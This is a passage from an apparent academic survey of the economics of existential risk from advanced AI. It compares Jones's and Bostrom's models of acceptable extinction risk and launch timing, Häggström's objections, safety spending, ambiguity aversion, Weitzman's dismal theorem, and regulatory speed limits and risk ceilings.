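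The case for accepting a 30 per cent extinction risk is stronger for a planner who cares only about people now alive. If we leave out future births and discount those people's welfare at 1 per cent a year, the calculation is the same as Jones's, and the benefit is that they live longer. To accept the same risk, a planner who cares equally about everyone who will ever live has to believe that longer lives would make the total population larger, and that this would be good.

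### How bad extinction is

The important assumption is that life today is 6 units of utility better than death; setting the utility of death at 0 is only a convention. If a year of life were worth eight years of consumption instead of six, a log-utility planner facing a yearly risk of 1 per cent would stop using AI after 20 years, with a total risk of 18 per cent instead of 33. At ten years, she would not start. The estimate of six comes from what people pay to avoid very small risks to themselves, so using it for a one-in-three chance that everyone dies is a large extrapolation.

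The catastrophe may also be better or worse than death. If it leaves welfare of $D$ instead of 0, the highest acceptable risk becomes

$$\delta^*=\frac{U_{AI}-U_0}{U_{AI}-D}.$$

If humanity lost control of AI but people went on living at half of today's welfare, $D$ would be 150 and, for infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, the cutoff would rise from 7.1 to 12.5 per cent. If the catastrophe were as bad as the singularity is good, $D$ would be −350 and the cutoff would fall to 3.6 per cent. Because the cutoff depends on how bad the catastrophe is, Jones's cutoffs should not be compared directly with a survey that asks about extinction and disempowerment together.

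Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Harsanyi's premises lead to the same conclusion if only the people now alive count. The same holds in Jones's model, even though it includes later generations, because the population never recovers from a loss. If a tenth of the people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller. In reality, the survivors of a disease might have more children, but nobody could rebuild the population after extinction, so better health would justify less extinction risk than it does in the model.

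Jones acknowledges that many people consider the shared risk worse, and that doing so would lower the cutoffs. A planner might think extinction is bad in itself, by an amount equal to all the welfare the world would have without AI, which makes $D$ −325. With a gamma of 2, she would accept a risk of up to 3.7 per cent for infinite consumption, and up to 18 per cent if the AI also halved mortality.

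### Extra weight on extinction

A planner who follows Buchak's rule with Rhoda's risk function, $r(p)=p^2$, replaces the probability of survival by its square. Neither Jones nor Buchak makes this calculation, but it needs only one change to the condition for adopting the AI:

$$(1-\delta)^2U_{AI}>U_0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}}.$$

| What the AI brings | Gamma | Cutoff under expected utility | Cutoff under Buchak's rule |
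|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1.01 | 35% | 19% |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 2 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Infinite consumption | 3 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 2 | 30% | 17% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 3 | 27% | 15% |

Squaring the survival probability roughly doubles the weight of a small risk, so it roughly halves the smaller cutoffs. In the simpler model, it is exactly equivalent to doubling the yearly risk $\delta$, because $(e^{-\delta T})^2=e^{-2\delta T}$. A log-utility planner who would have accepted a 33 per cent risk when $\delta$ was 1 per cent should now refuse to start.

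Using Buchak's rule instead of expected utility can change the decision for risks in the range that researchers report. If the AI would bring infinite consumption and halve mortality, an expected utility maximiser with a gamma of 2 would accept a risk of 10 per cent (the median answer in the survey) or 18 per cent (close to the mean). A planner who follows Buchak's rule would accept the 10 per cent risk but refuse the 18 per cent risk.

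Even so, her attitude to risk matters less than the curvature of her utility. Buchak's five-to-one limit on reasonable caution corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, which would lower the cutoff from 7.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent. By contrast, raising gamma from 1.01 to 2 lowers the cutoff for the same prize from 93 per cent to 7.1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If the AI might instead produce a long and miserable future, giving extra weight to bad outcomes would count even more heavily against adopting it.

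### Now or never

All the cutoffs in the second model compare adopting a dangerous AI with a world that never adopts it, keeps growing at 2 per cent a year and carries no risk of extinction. The gamble would be worth less if that world could grow faster. If weaker but safe AI systems could raise its growth to 4 per cent, for example, the extinction risk worth accepting in exchange for infinite consumption would fall from 7.1 to 4.8 per cent, with a gamma of 2.

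The highest cutoffs depend most on what would happen without advanced AI. The 91 per cent figure assumes that mortality would otherwise stay at today's rate forever. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years anyway, the same formula gives about 22 per cent. With the usual discounting, this assumption would lower the cutoff from 30 per cent to 21 per cent.

Extinction risks from other sources, such as engineered diseases, would instead raise the acceptable risk from AI, because refusing the gamble would no longer guarantee survival. Suppose humanity had a 5 per cent chance of dying out at once without the AI, and no such risk if it adopted the AI and the AI worked. $U_0$ would then be 5 per cent lower, and the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1 to 11.8 per cent.

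Jones also leaves out research that could make AI safer, and notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough to justify adopting the AI today. With infinite consumption, a gamma of 2 and a present risk of 5 per cent, adopting at once is worth 0.95 × 350 = 332.5, compared with 325 for never adopting. But if ten years of safety research would reduce the risk to 1 per cent, waiting would be worth about 339.

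## When to launch advanced AI and how much to spend on safety

In that last example, ten years of safety research were worth waiting for. But people die during a delay, and each further year of research may achieve less than the one before. A planner therefore has to decide how long to wait and how much to spend on making the AI safer in the meantime.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be best for the people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He leaves later generations for future work, although much of his earlier writing was about them.

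His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

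$$(1-x)\times1400>40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx97.1\%.$$

If the AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. Jones's highest cutoffs also came from cases where AI lengthened lives, but he assumed AI would halve mortality, while Bostrom assumed it would reduce mortality by a factor of 35.

### What another year of waiting costs

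Bostrom then lets the planner choose the date. Let $m_0=1/40$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1=1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe, $p$, falls at a proportional rate $r$ as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

$$r\,p+m_1>m_0(1-p).$$

The left side is the benefit of waiting. It consists of the reduction in risk and the extra time that everyone is sure to live. The right side is the cost, which is the rate at which people die who would have survived the launch. The planner should therefore launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

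$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. At first, waiting reduces the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year, and the extra time is worth another 0.07 points. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses 2 points a year. Waiting therefore gains slightly more than it loses. After eight months the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, the gain and the loss are equal, and the planner should launch.

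The next table gives this threshold for different rates of progress, with the best delay for three levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
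| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but that repeats the figure for an initial risk of 80 per cent, and Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If a risk of 50 per cent falls by a relative 1 per cent a year, a year's delay lowers it by half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 per cent of people die, and the launch would have saved half of them on average, so the delay loses more lives than it saves. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, it reaches 1 per cent in about 20 months, and further delay gains little. The longest delays are best at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes decades to finish.

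### Discounting and better lives

The 97 per cent cutoff relies on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years and 40 expected years about 18, so the cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching falls to 44 per cent. The best delay changes less. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

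Discounting can also shorten the best delay. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it, an impatient planner wants to reach the better life sooner, and the best delay falls to 6.7 years. But even an infinitely good life after the launch would not justify launching at a risk of 50 per cent if research was still removing a tenth of that risk each year, because the most important thing would be to reach that life at all.

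### A concave utility function for years of life

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a CRRA function of discounted, quality-adjusted years of life. His main value for gamma is 0.26, which comes from health economics studies that estimate how people value length of life. Jones uses much higher values in his models, from 1 to 3, but those apply to consumption.

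The table compares the best delays with and without this curvature. Both versions assume 3 per cent discounting and a life twice as good after the launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20%: linear, concave | Initial risk 50%: linear, concave | Initial risk 80%: linear, concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none, 4 days | none, 4.4 years | 27 years, 32 years |
| 10% | none, 1.1 years | 6.7 years, 8.4 years | 11.1 years, 12.5 years |
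| 50% | 1.9 years, 2.3 years | 3.2 years, 3.6 years | 3.9 years, 4.2 years |
| 90% | 1.1 years, 1.2 years | 1.5 years, 1.6 years | 1.7 years, 1.8 years |

Concave utility matters most when a planner with linear utility would launch immediately or almost immediately. In other cases it delays the launch by months or a few years. Even with concave utility, the planner accepts high risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, she launches once it reaches 20.6 per cent.

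Bostrom concludes that even substantial aversion to risk does not radically alter the picture. But a gamma of 0.26 implies little caution. Someone with this utility function would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying immediately in exchange for twice as many years if she lived. A higher gamma could greatly reduce the risk she would take. If she had to choose between a certain 40 years and a gamble on 1,400, without discounting, the highest chance of immediate death she would accept is 93 per cent with a gamma of 0.26, 83 per cent with 0.5 and 30 per cent with 0.9. With a gamma of 1 or more, she would refuse any risk of immediate death. Estimates from health economics support a low gamma, but applying them to 1,400 years means extrapolating far beyond ordinary lifespans.

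Bostrom averages a person's years over the ordinary risks of death before applying his concave utility function, so only the launch counts as a gamble. But a woman who dies of a stroke during the delay loses as much as one whom the launch kills. His calculation therefore makes waiting look safer than it is, and the table probably exaggerates how much a gamma of 0.26 should lengthen the delay.

The four-day delay in the table creates another problem. The function gives enormous weight to a person's first few remaining days, so it is always worth having a little more time before taking the risk. Four days later, the risk is almost unchanged and the survivors still have 40 years left on average, so repeating the calculation gives another four-day delay. Like Clara, a planner who recalculated each time would keep abandoning the plan she thought best. She would never launch, although at every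 stage she would prefer launching in four days to never launching.

### Pausing at the last step

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to examine, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore separates the time needed to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence) from any pause between building and launching it.

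In half of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. A pause of 1.3 years therefore removes almost half the risk, while the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and AGI would normally take five years to build, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5 per cent. Bostrom sums up this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it would if AGI were built at the normal pace and launched without a pause.

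Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the finished system and then pause depends on a burst of progress at the start of the pause. He assumes the rates of progress, and if having the finished system helped researchers less than he expects, there would be less reason to hurry. Hurrying also helps only if developers do pause once they have the system. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including coming too early, moving the work to less careful countries or to the military, and turning into a permanent ban. He thinks it less dangerous for a leading company to use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, but such leads may last only a few months.

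The planner can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, she starts out thinking that seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, are equally likely. She runs a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of 30 per cent fails 30 per cent of its tests. She launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

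| If safety research is slow or faster in the middle years | Average delay without tests | Average delay with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

The tests raise expected utility by about 3 to 4 per cent in both cases. In the second case she accepts a slightly higher average risk because she no longer has to delay every system as long as the dangerous ones. But tests have this value only if a bad result can delay the launch.

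### Whose risk it is

Averages over the whole population hide large differences in the best launch date for each person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. By his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth a year, someone with 10 years left should want to launch once it reaches 48 per cent, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it is 11 per cent. From an initial risk of 50 per cent, the first would wait four months and the second 14 years. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off would usually favour an earlier date.

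In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He thinks most people would not accept a 95 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even a 1 per cent risk, for the chance of living to 1,000. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström anticipates the reply that people misjudge what a much longer and healthier life would be worth to them. He considers this reply a form of paternalism, which is especially hard to defend when a mistake would kill everyone.

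Many people also care what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old may want a later launch for their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. Concern for people who do not yet exist is not offset in this way. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, and that people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations. They could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6.3 per cent.

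Counting only average life expectancy has strange results even for people now alive. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 96 per cent of people, picked at random, and gives each of the other 320 million a further 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, so under the simple model the launch should go ahead. Almost everyone would call it monstrous. Yet a launch with a 96 per cent chance of killing everyone gives each person the same prospects and is worse for later generations.

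Bostrom does not think his analysis by itself supports any particular policy. He has replied that the choice between launching now and never launching is not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, since the later models allow for waiting and risk aversion. Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because readers may take the paper as advice while Bostrom can say he only worked out what one moral view implies. That is a reasonable thing to work out, but the later models still count a shared risk of extinction only as the sum of individual deaths, which is the feature that matters most here.

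### Paying for safety

Waiting makes AI safer only if someone does the research, and more money might make the risk fall faster. In a 2025 paper on how much to spend, Jones starts from the value that governments place on preventing deaths. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, and this includes only the person's own risk.

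This sum is the value of removing the risk completely. The right budget also depends on how large the risk is, how long it lasts, how much spending can reduce it, and how quickly further spending becomes less useful. Jones finds that most of the scenarios he considers justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year.

A simplified calculation shows why the effectiveness of spending matters so much. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Removing that half would be worth 50,000 dollars a person. If GDP is 90,000 dollars a person, spending 1 per cent of it for ten years costs 9,000 dollars a person. Suppose also that the remaining removable risk halves each time yearly spending rises by a fixed amount. The table shows the best budget for different sizes of that amount.

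| Yearly spending that halves the removable risk | Best yearly spending | Share of removable risk that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP | 97% |
| 1% of GDP | 1.9% of GDP | 74% |
| 2% of GDP | 1.9% of GDP | 48% |
| 3% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP | 22% |
| 4% of GDP | nothing | 0% |

A small budget is enough if safety is very cheap, and spending is not worthwhile if it is very expensive. Similarly, delays were shortest when research was very fast or very slow. A larger initial risk changes the best budget most when safety is expensive. If the initial risk were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the best budget in the last row would rise from nothing to about 13 per cent of GDP.

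A low estimate of how well safety research works can be a reason to spend nothing when the risk is small, but not when it is large. Nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of research would reduce the risk of extinction from AI, yet the right budget depends on this as much as on the value of a life. This uncertainty is a reason to spend early on finding out which kinds of research work.

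### Risk from time and risk from progress

Whether faster progress is dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. Some dangers build up with time. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk of a catastrophic war every year, however fast science advances. Other dangers come with each new technology, so the risk depends on how many technologies are developed rather than how many years pass.

Suppose that humanity has to pass through 50 dangerous stages of technology before it is safe, and normally takes a year over each.

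| Source of the risk | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for each year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.2% for each stage | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% for each stage, rising to 0.4% if people hurry | 9.5% | 18.2% |

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study both kinds of risk in their work on growth and human survival, most recently revised in 2026. Faster growth can lower the first kind by shortening the time spent at each dangerous stage. It doesn't lower the second kind in this way, and it raises total risk if people take less care.

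Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety, because they put a higher monetary value on their lives as they get richer. With Jones's function for a gamma of 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 times a year's consumption to 13 times. As Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raised the risk at first.

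This is a good argument for growth in general if governments act on what their citizens would pay, but a weaker one for hurrying to launch superintelligence. Most of the danger from the launch comes from a single step, and taking that step sooner leaves less time to prepare. Safety spending also has to come before the launch, so a society that becomes rich only because the AI worked gets the money too late to make that AI safe.

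### Four assumptions behind the disagreement

Bostrom's formula shows how much the recommended delay depends on whose lives count, the curvature of utility, the discount rate, and what would happen without the launch. Every row in the next table starts from a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with it, no discounting | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
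| The same, but with 3% discounting | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| The same, but with a gamma of 0.26 | 20.6% | 8.4 years |
| As in the first row, but ordinary medicine gives people 80 years without AI | 10.0% | 15.3 years |
| As in the first row, but AI gives people only 60 years | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| All later generations count, and other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |

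The last row follows a rule that Bostrom attributes to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. A planner who wants humanity to survive should wait until the yearly improvement in AI's safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Ordinary deaths do not affect her decision, because new generations replace the people who die. For her, the loss from waiting is therefore 0.1 per cent a year instead of 2.5 per cent, so she waits four times as long and accepts only about a twentieth of the risk.

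Curvature makes little difference in this table, although it mattered greatly in Jones's growth models. In Jones's models, extra consumption soon adds little to utility, but with Bostrom's gamma of 0.26, additional centuries of life keep most of their value. Someone who thinks a life of 100 years is nearly as good as one of 1,400 should accept far less risk than Bostrom's tables suggest.

Counting later generations favours a long delay only if the delay makes AI safer. Suppose that safety research achieved nothing, that humanity without superintelligence always ran a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that a successful launch would let it survive for a million years. Without the launch, humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, so a planner who wanted to maximise humanity's expected survival time should launch at any risk below 99.9 per cent. But if humanity could remove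 those dangers in other ways and last a million years without superintelligence, the same planner should accept no risk from launching it.

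## Unknown probabilities, heavy tails and limits on risk

Jones and Bostrom work out how large a risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting, but a planner who wants to use their cutoffs also has to know how large the risk is, and nobody knows that for advanced AI. Savage would have her use her own degree of belief. Many people think a guess should count for less than a known chance, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example of this view in 1961.

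### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Each of four bets pays 100 dollars if the ball is one of certain colours.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

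Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If they prefer A to B because they think it more likely to win, they must give black a probability below 1/3. If they prefer D to C for the same reason, they must give yellow a probability below 1/3. But black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so no degrees of belief fit both choices. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D. Savage took back his first answers to Allais's problem, but Ellsberg reported that Savage stood by his choices in this one.

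In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows these preferences. The agent starts with a set $S$ of probability distributions that she considers plausible. She works out the expected utility of an option under each of them and judges the option by the lowest result:

$$V(\text{option})=\min_{p\in S}\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

She then picks the option with the highest $V$, so economists call the rule maxmin expected utility. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and she considers every mix of black and yellow plausible, $V$ is 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

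The rule makes her assume the worst about each bet separately, so she values B as if the urn had no black balls and C as if it had no yellow ones, which cannot both be true. She also violates independence. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to her, but a coin toss between them gives her exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, and they add an axiom under which such hedging never makes her worse off.

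A dealer can exploit her as he exploited Clara and Rhoda. Suppose she holds bet D, and the dealer offers to swap it for C if the ball turns out not to be yellow. If she learns that it isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so she will accept. Before the draw, however, planning to accept amounts to holding C, which is worth half as much to her as D, so she would pay him to withdraw the offer.

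### A risk between 1 and 20 per cent

In Jones's second model, with a gamma of 2, the planner's total welfare is 325 if she refuses the AI and 350 if the AI succeeds and brings infinite consumption. If it also halves mortality, success is worth about 467. In this example, she considers any extinction risk from 1 to 20 per cent plausible and follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

| Plausible range of risk | Lowest expected welfare, infinite consumption | Lowest expected welfare, mortality also halved |
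|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | 332.5: adopt | 443: adopt |
| 1 to 20% | 280: refuse | 373: adopt |
| 0 to 70% | 105: refuse | 140: refuse |

Only the top of the range affects her decision. She refuses infinite consumption because she treats the risk as 20 per cent, and new evidence that it is probably close to 1 per cent would not change her decision as long as 20 per cent remained plausible. The last row uses the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of AI researchers' answers in 2023. She must refuse both offers if she takes all those answers seriously and should accept both if she trusts only the optimists, but the rule does not specify which answers to use.

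Expected utility has a similar difficulty. In a single choice like this one, an expected utility maximiser needs only the average of the risks she considers possible. If infinite consumption is the AI's only benefit, she adopts it when that average is below 7.1 per cent. If she spreads her belief evenly from 1 to 20 per cent, the average is 10.5 per cent and she refuses. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 2 per cent is as likely as 10 to 20, the average is 6.3 per cent and she accepts. Neither distribution is obviously the right description of ignorance.

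A compromise is to give some weight to the best case too. If the planner takes a weighted average of the values at 1 and 20 per cent, which are 346.5 and 280, she adopts the AI only if the worst case gets less than about 32 per cent of the weight. She then has to choose the weight as well as the range.

A worst-case rule does not always favour refusing, either. Suppose humanity also runs a risk of dying out at once from other causes, somewhere between 0 and 15 per cent, and a successful AI would remove that risk. The worst case for refusing is then 0.85 × 325, or about 276. This is slightly less than the 280 for adopting, so the cautious planner should adopt the AI.

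### The St Petersburg game in reverse

Unknown probabilities can dominate a decision even for someone who follows ordinary expected utility. Weitzman (2009) suggests in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that economists may therefore not need a separate theory of aversion to unknown probabilities. His argument replaces the prizes in the St Petersburg game with losses.

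Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe whose size depends on coin tosses. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, consumption falls to $1/2^n$ of its present level. With a gamma of 2, utility is $1-1/c$, so the loss of utility is $2^n-1$.

| First heads on toss | Consumption left (today = 1) | Probability | Loss of utility | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 0.00050 |
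| 2 | 1/4 | 1 in 4,000 | 3 | 0.00075 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 in 8,000 | 7 | 0.00088 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 in 1,024,000 | 1,023 | 0.00100 |

Each further toss adds almost exactly 0.001 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. A society with this utility function would give up any amount short of its entire consumption to remove the risk. The function's upper limit does not prevent an infinite expected loss, because the function has no lower limit.

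A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme results falls off slowly. Weitzman argues that we get such tails whenever we have to learn about a risk from limited data. Suppose that growth follows a bell curve, but we must estimate the curve's width from only ten observations. Once we allow for the chance that the true width is larger than our estimate, the next result follows Student's t distribution, which looks similar to a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails. The chance of a result ten standard deviations below the average rises from about 8 in $10^{24}$ to about 8 in 10 million.

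In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size, measured as the drop in log consumption, while the value of extra consumption to the survivors rises exponentially with that size. As a result, there is no limit to how much people would give up today for one more sure unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make that amount finite. With a gamma above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity.

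His own example is climate change. From 22 published studies and an estimate of the further greenhouse gases that warming would release, he put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent, and above 20°C at about 1 per cent. He called these figures wildly uncertain, but thought the uncertainty was a reason to take the tail more seriously. He also named runaway computer systems as one of perhaps half a dozen other dangers whose worst cases might be comparable, although he considered climate change more worrying.

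### Nordhaus's reply and the effect of a floor

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs stronger assumptions than a heavy tail. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$, so that a smaller $k$ means a heavier tail. For a gamma above 1, expected utility is finite only if

$$k+2>\gamma.$$

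If $k$ is 1, each further halving of consumption is about a quarter as likely as the one before. The tail is still heavy, but expected utility is finite if gamma is 2 and minus infinity if gamma is 3.5. Weitzman's distribution has a heavier tail than any of these, because he applies Student's t to the logarithm of consumption.

Nordhaus also rejects a utility function with no lower limit. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and we could deflect it for 10 trillion dollars. Someone with such a function should pay even if the probability of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

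Weitzman sets a floor on consumption at the level where people would die, and ties it to the value of a life. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption and gamma is 2, the floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. The floor makes every expected loss finite, but the size of the loss can depend heavily on where the floor is. The next table gives the certain loss of consumption that would be as bad as the catastrophe decided by coin tosses, first with a floor of about 0.1 per cent and then with one about a thousand times lower.

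| Lowest possible consumption (today = 1) | Equivalent certain loss, gamma 2 | Equivalent certain loss, gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1/1,048,576 | 2.0% | 98% |
| No floor | everything | everything |

With a gamma of 2, the exact floor hardly matters, just as the exact size of the casino's bank hardly mattered in the St Petersburg game. With a gamma of 3, the risk is as bad as losing either half of all consumption or nearly all of it, depending on which of two floors is chosen, and nobody has any experience of consumption at either level. This supports Weitzman's complaint that a limit can remove the infinity without resolving the difficulty.

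The value assigned to survival matters in the same way when the probability is known. Weitzman considers a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With a gamma of 2 and survival worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people should give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid it. The figure falls to 33 per cent if survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and to about 3 per cent if it is worth 6 times, the value Jones uses for a single year of life.

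Nordhaus suggests repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer events to find out whether the tail controls a decision. A city might first plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If planning for earthquakes that come once in 1,000 or 10,000 years barely changes that distance, the city can stop there. If the distance keeps growing, no best policy exists. He finds that past collapses in consumption do not appear to have a heavy enough tail for the dismal theorem to apply, and concludes that nobody has yet found a real case of it. Weitzman argues, however, that we can learn little from past data about disasters outside the range of experience.

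A better objection is that the theorem does not include a choice between policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would be equally bad under every option and should not affect the choice. Ways of avoiding one danger can also have heavy tails. Weitzman asks, without claiming to know, how the risks of climate change compare with those of nuclear power or of engineering the climate, and whether his theorem, taken too literally, would stop all progress.

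The theorem adds less to the analysis of human extinction than it seems to. Jones gives death a fixed utility, so the expected loss is finite, and a risk of several per cent matters without extrapolation into the tail. The theorem does apply to futures much worse than extinction if nothing limits how bad they can be.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more

If a calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows, a regulator might prefer to limit what developers may do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which form of regulation works best when a firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. The firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot undo any step. It learns both by scaling up and by waiting.

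The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may go by each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have.

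Suppose, as a simplified example, that a further step would benefit society by 10 units if the technology is safe and harm it by 90 if not. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 5 per cent, so she expects a gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and permits the step. The firm gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm, so it holds back only if it believes the probability of harm is above 25 per cent. At that level, society would also expect to lose from the step. If the firm learns nothing more, it goes ahead and society's expected gain is still 5. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

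If the set of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. But the guarantee protects her only against the firm's knowledge and motives, not against mistakes in her own probabilities. In the example, if the evidence really supports a danger of 15 per cent, the permitted step has an expected loss of 5 units. The rule therefore does not provide a limit for someone who wants one because she trusts no one's estimate of the risk. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out competition.

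### A risk ceiling with a deadline

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting the risk itself, for example to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Governments also worry that a foreign rival will overtake them if they slow their own companies down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay.

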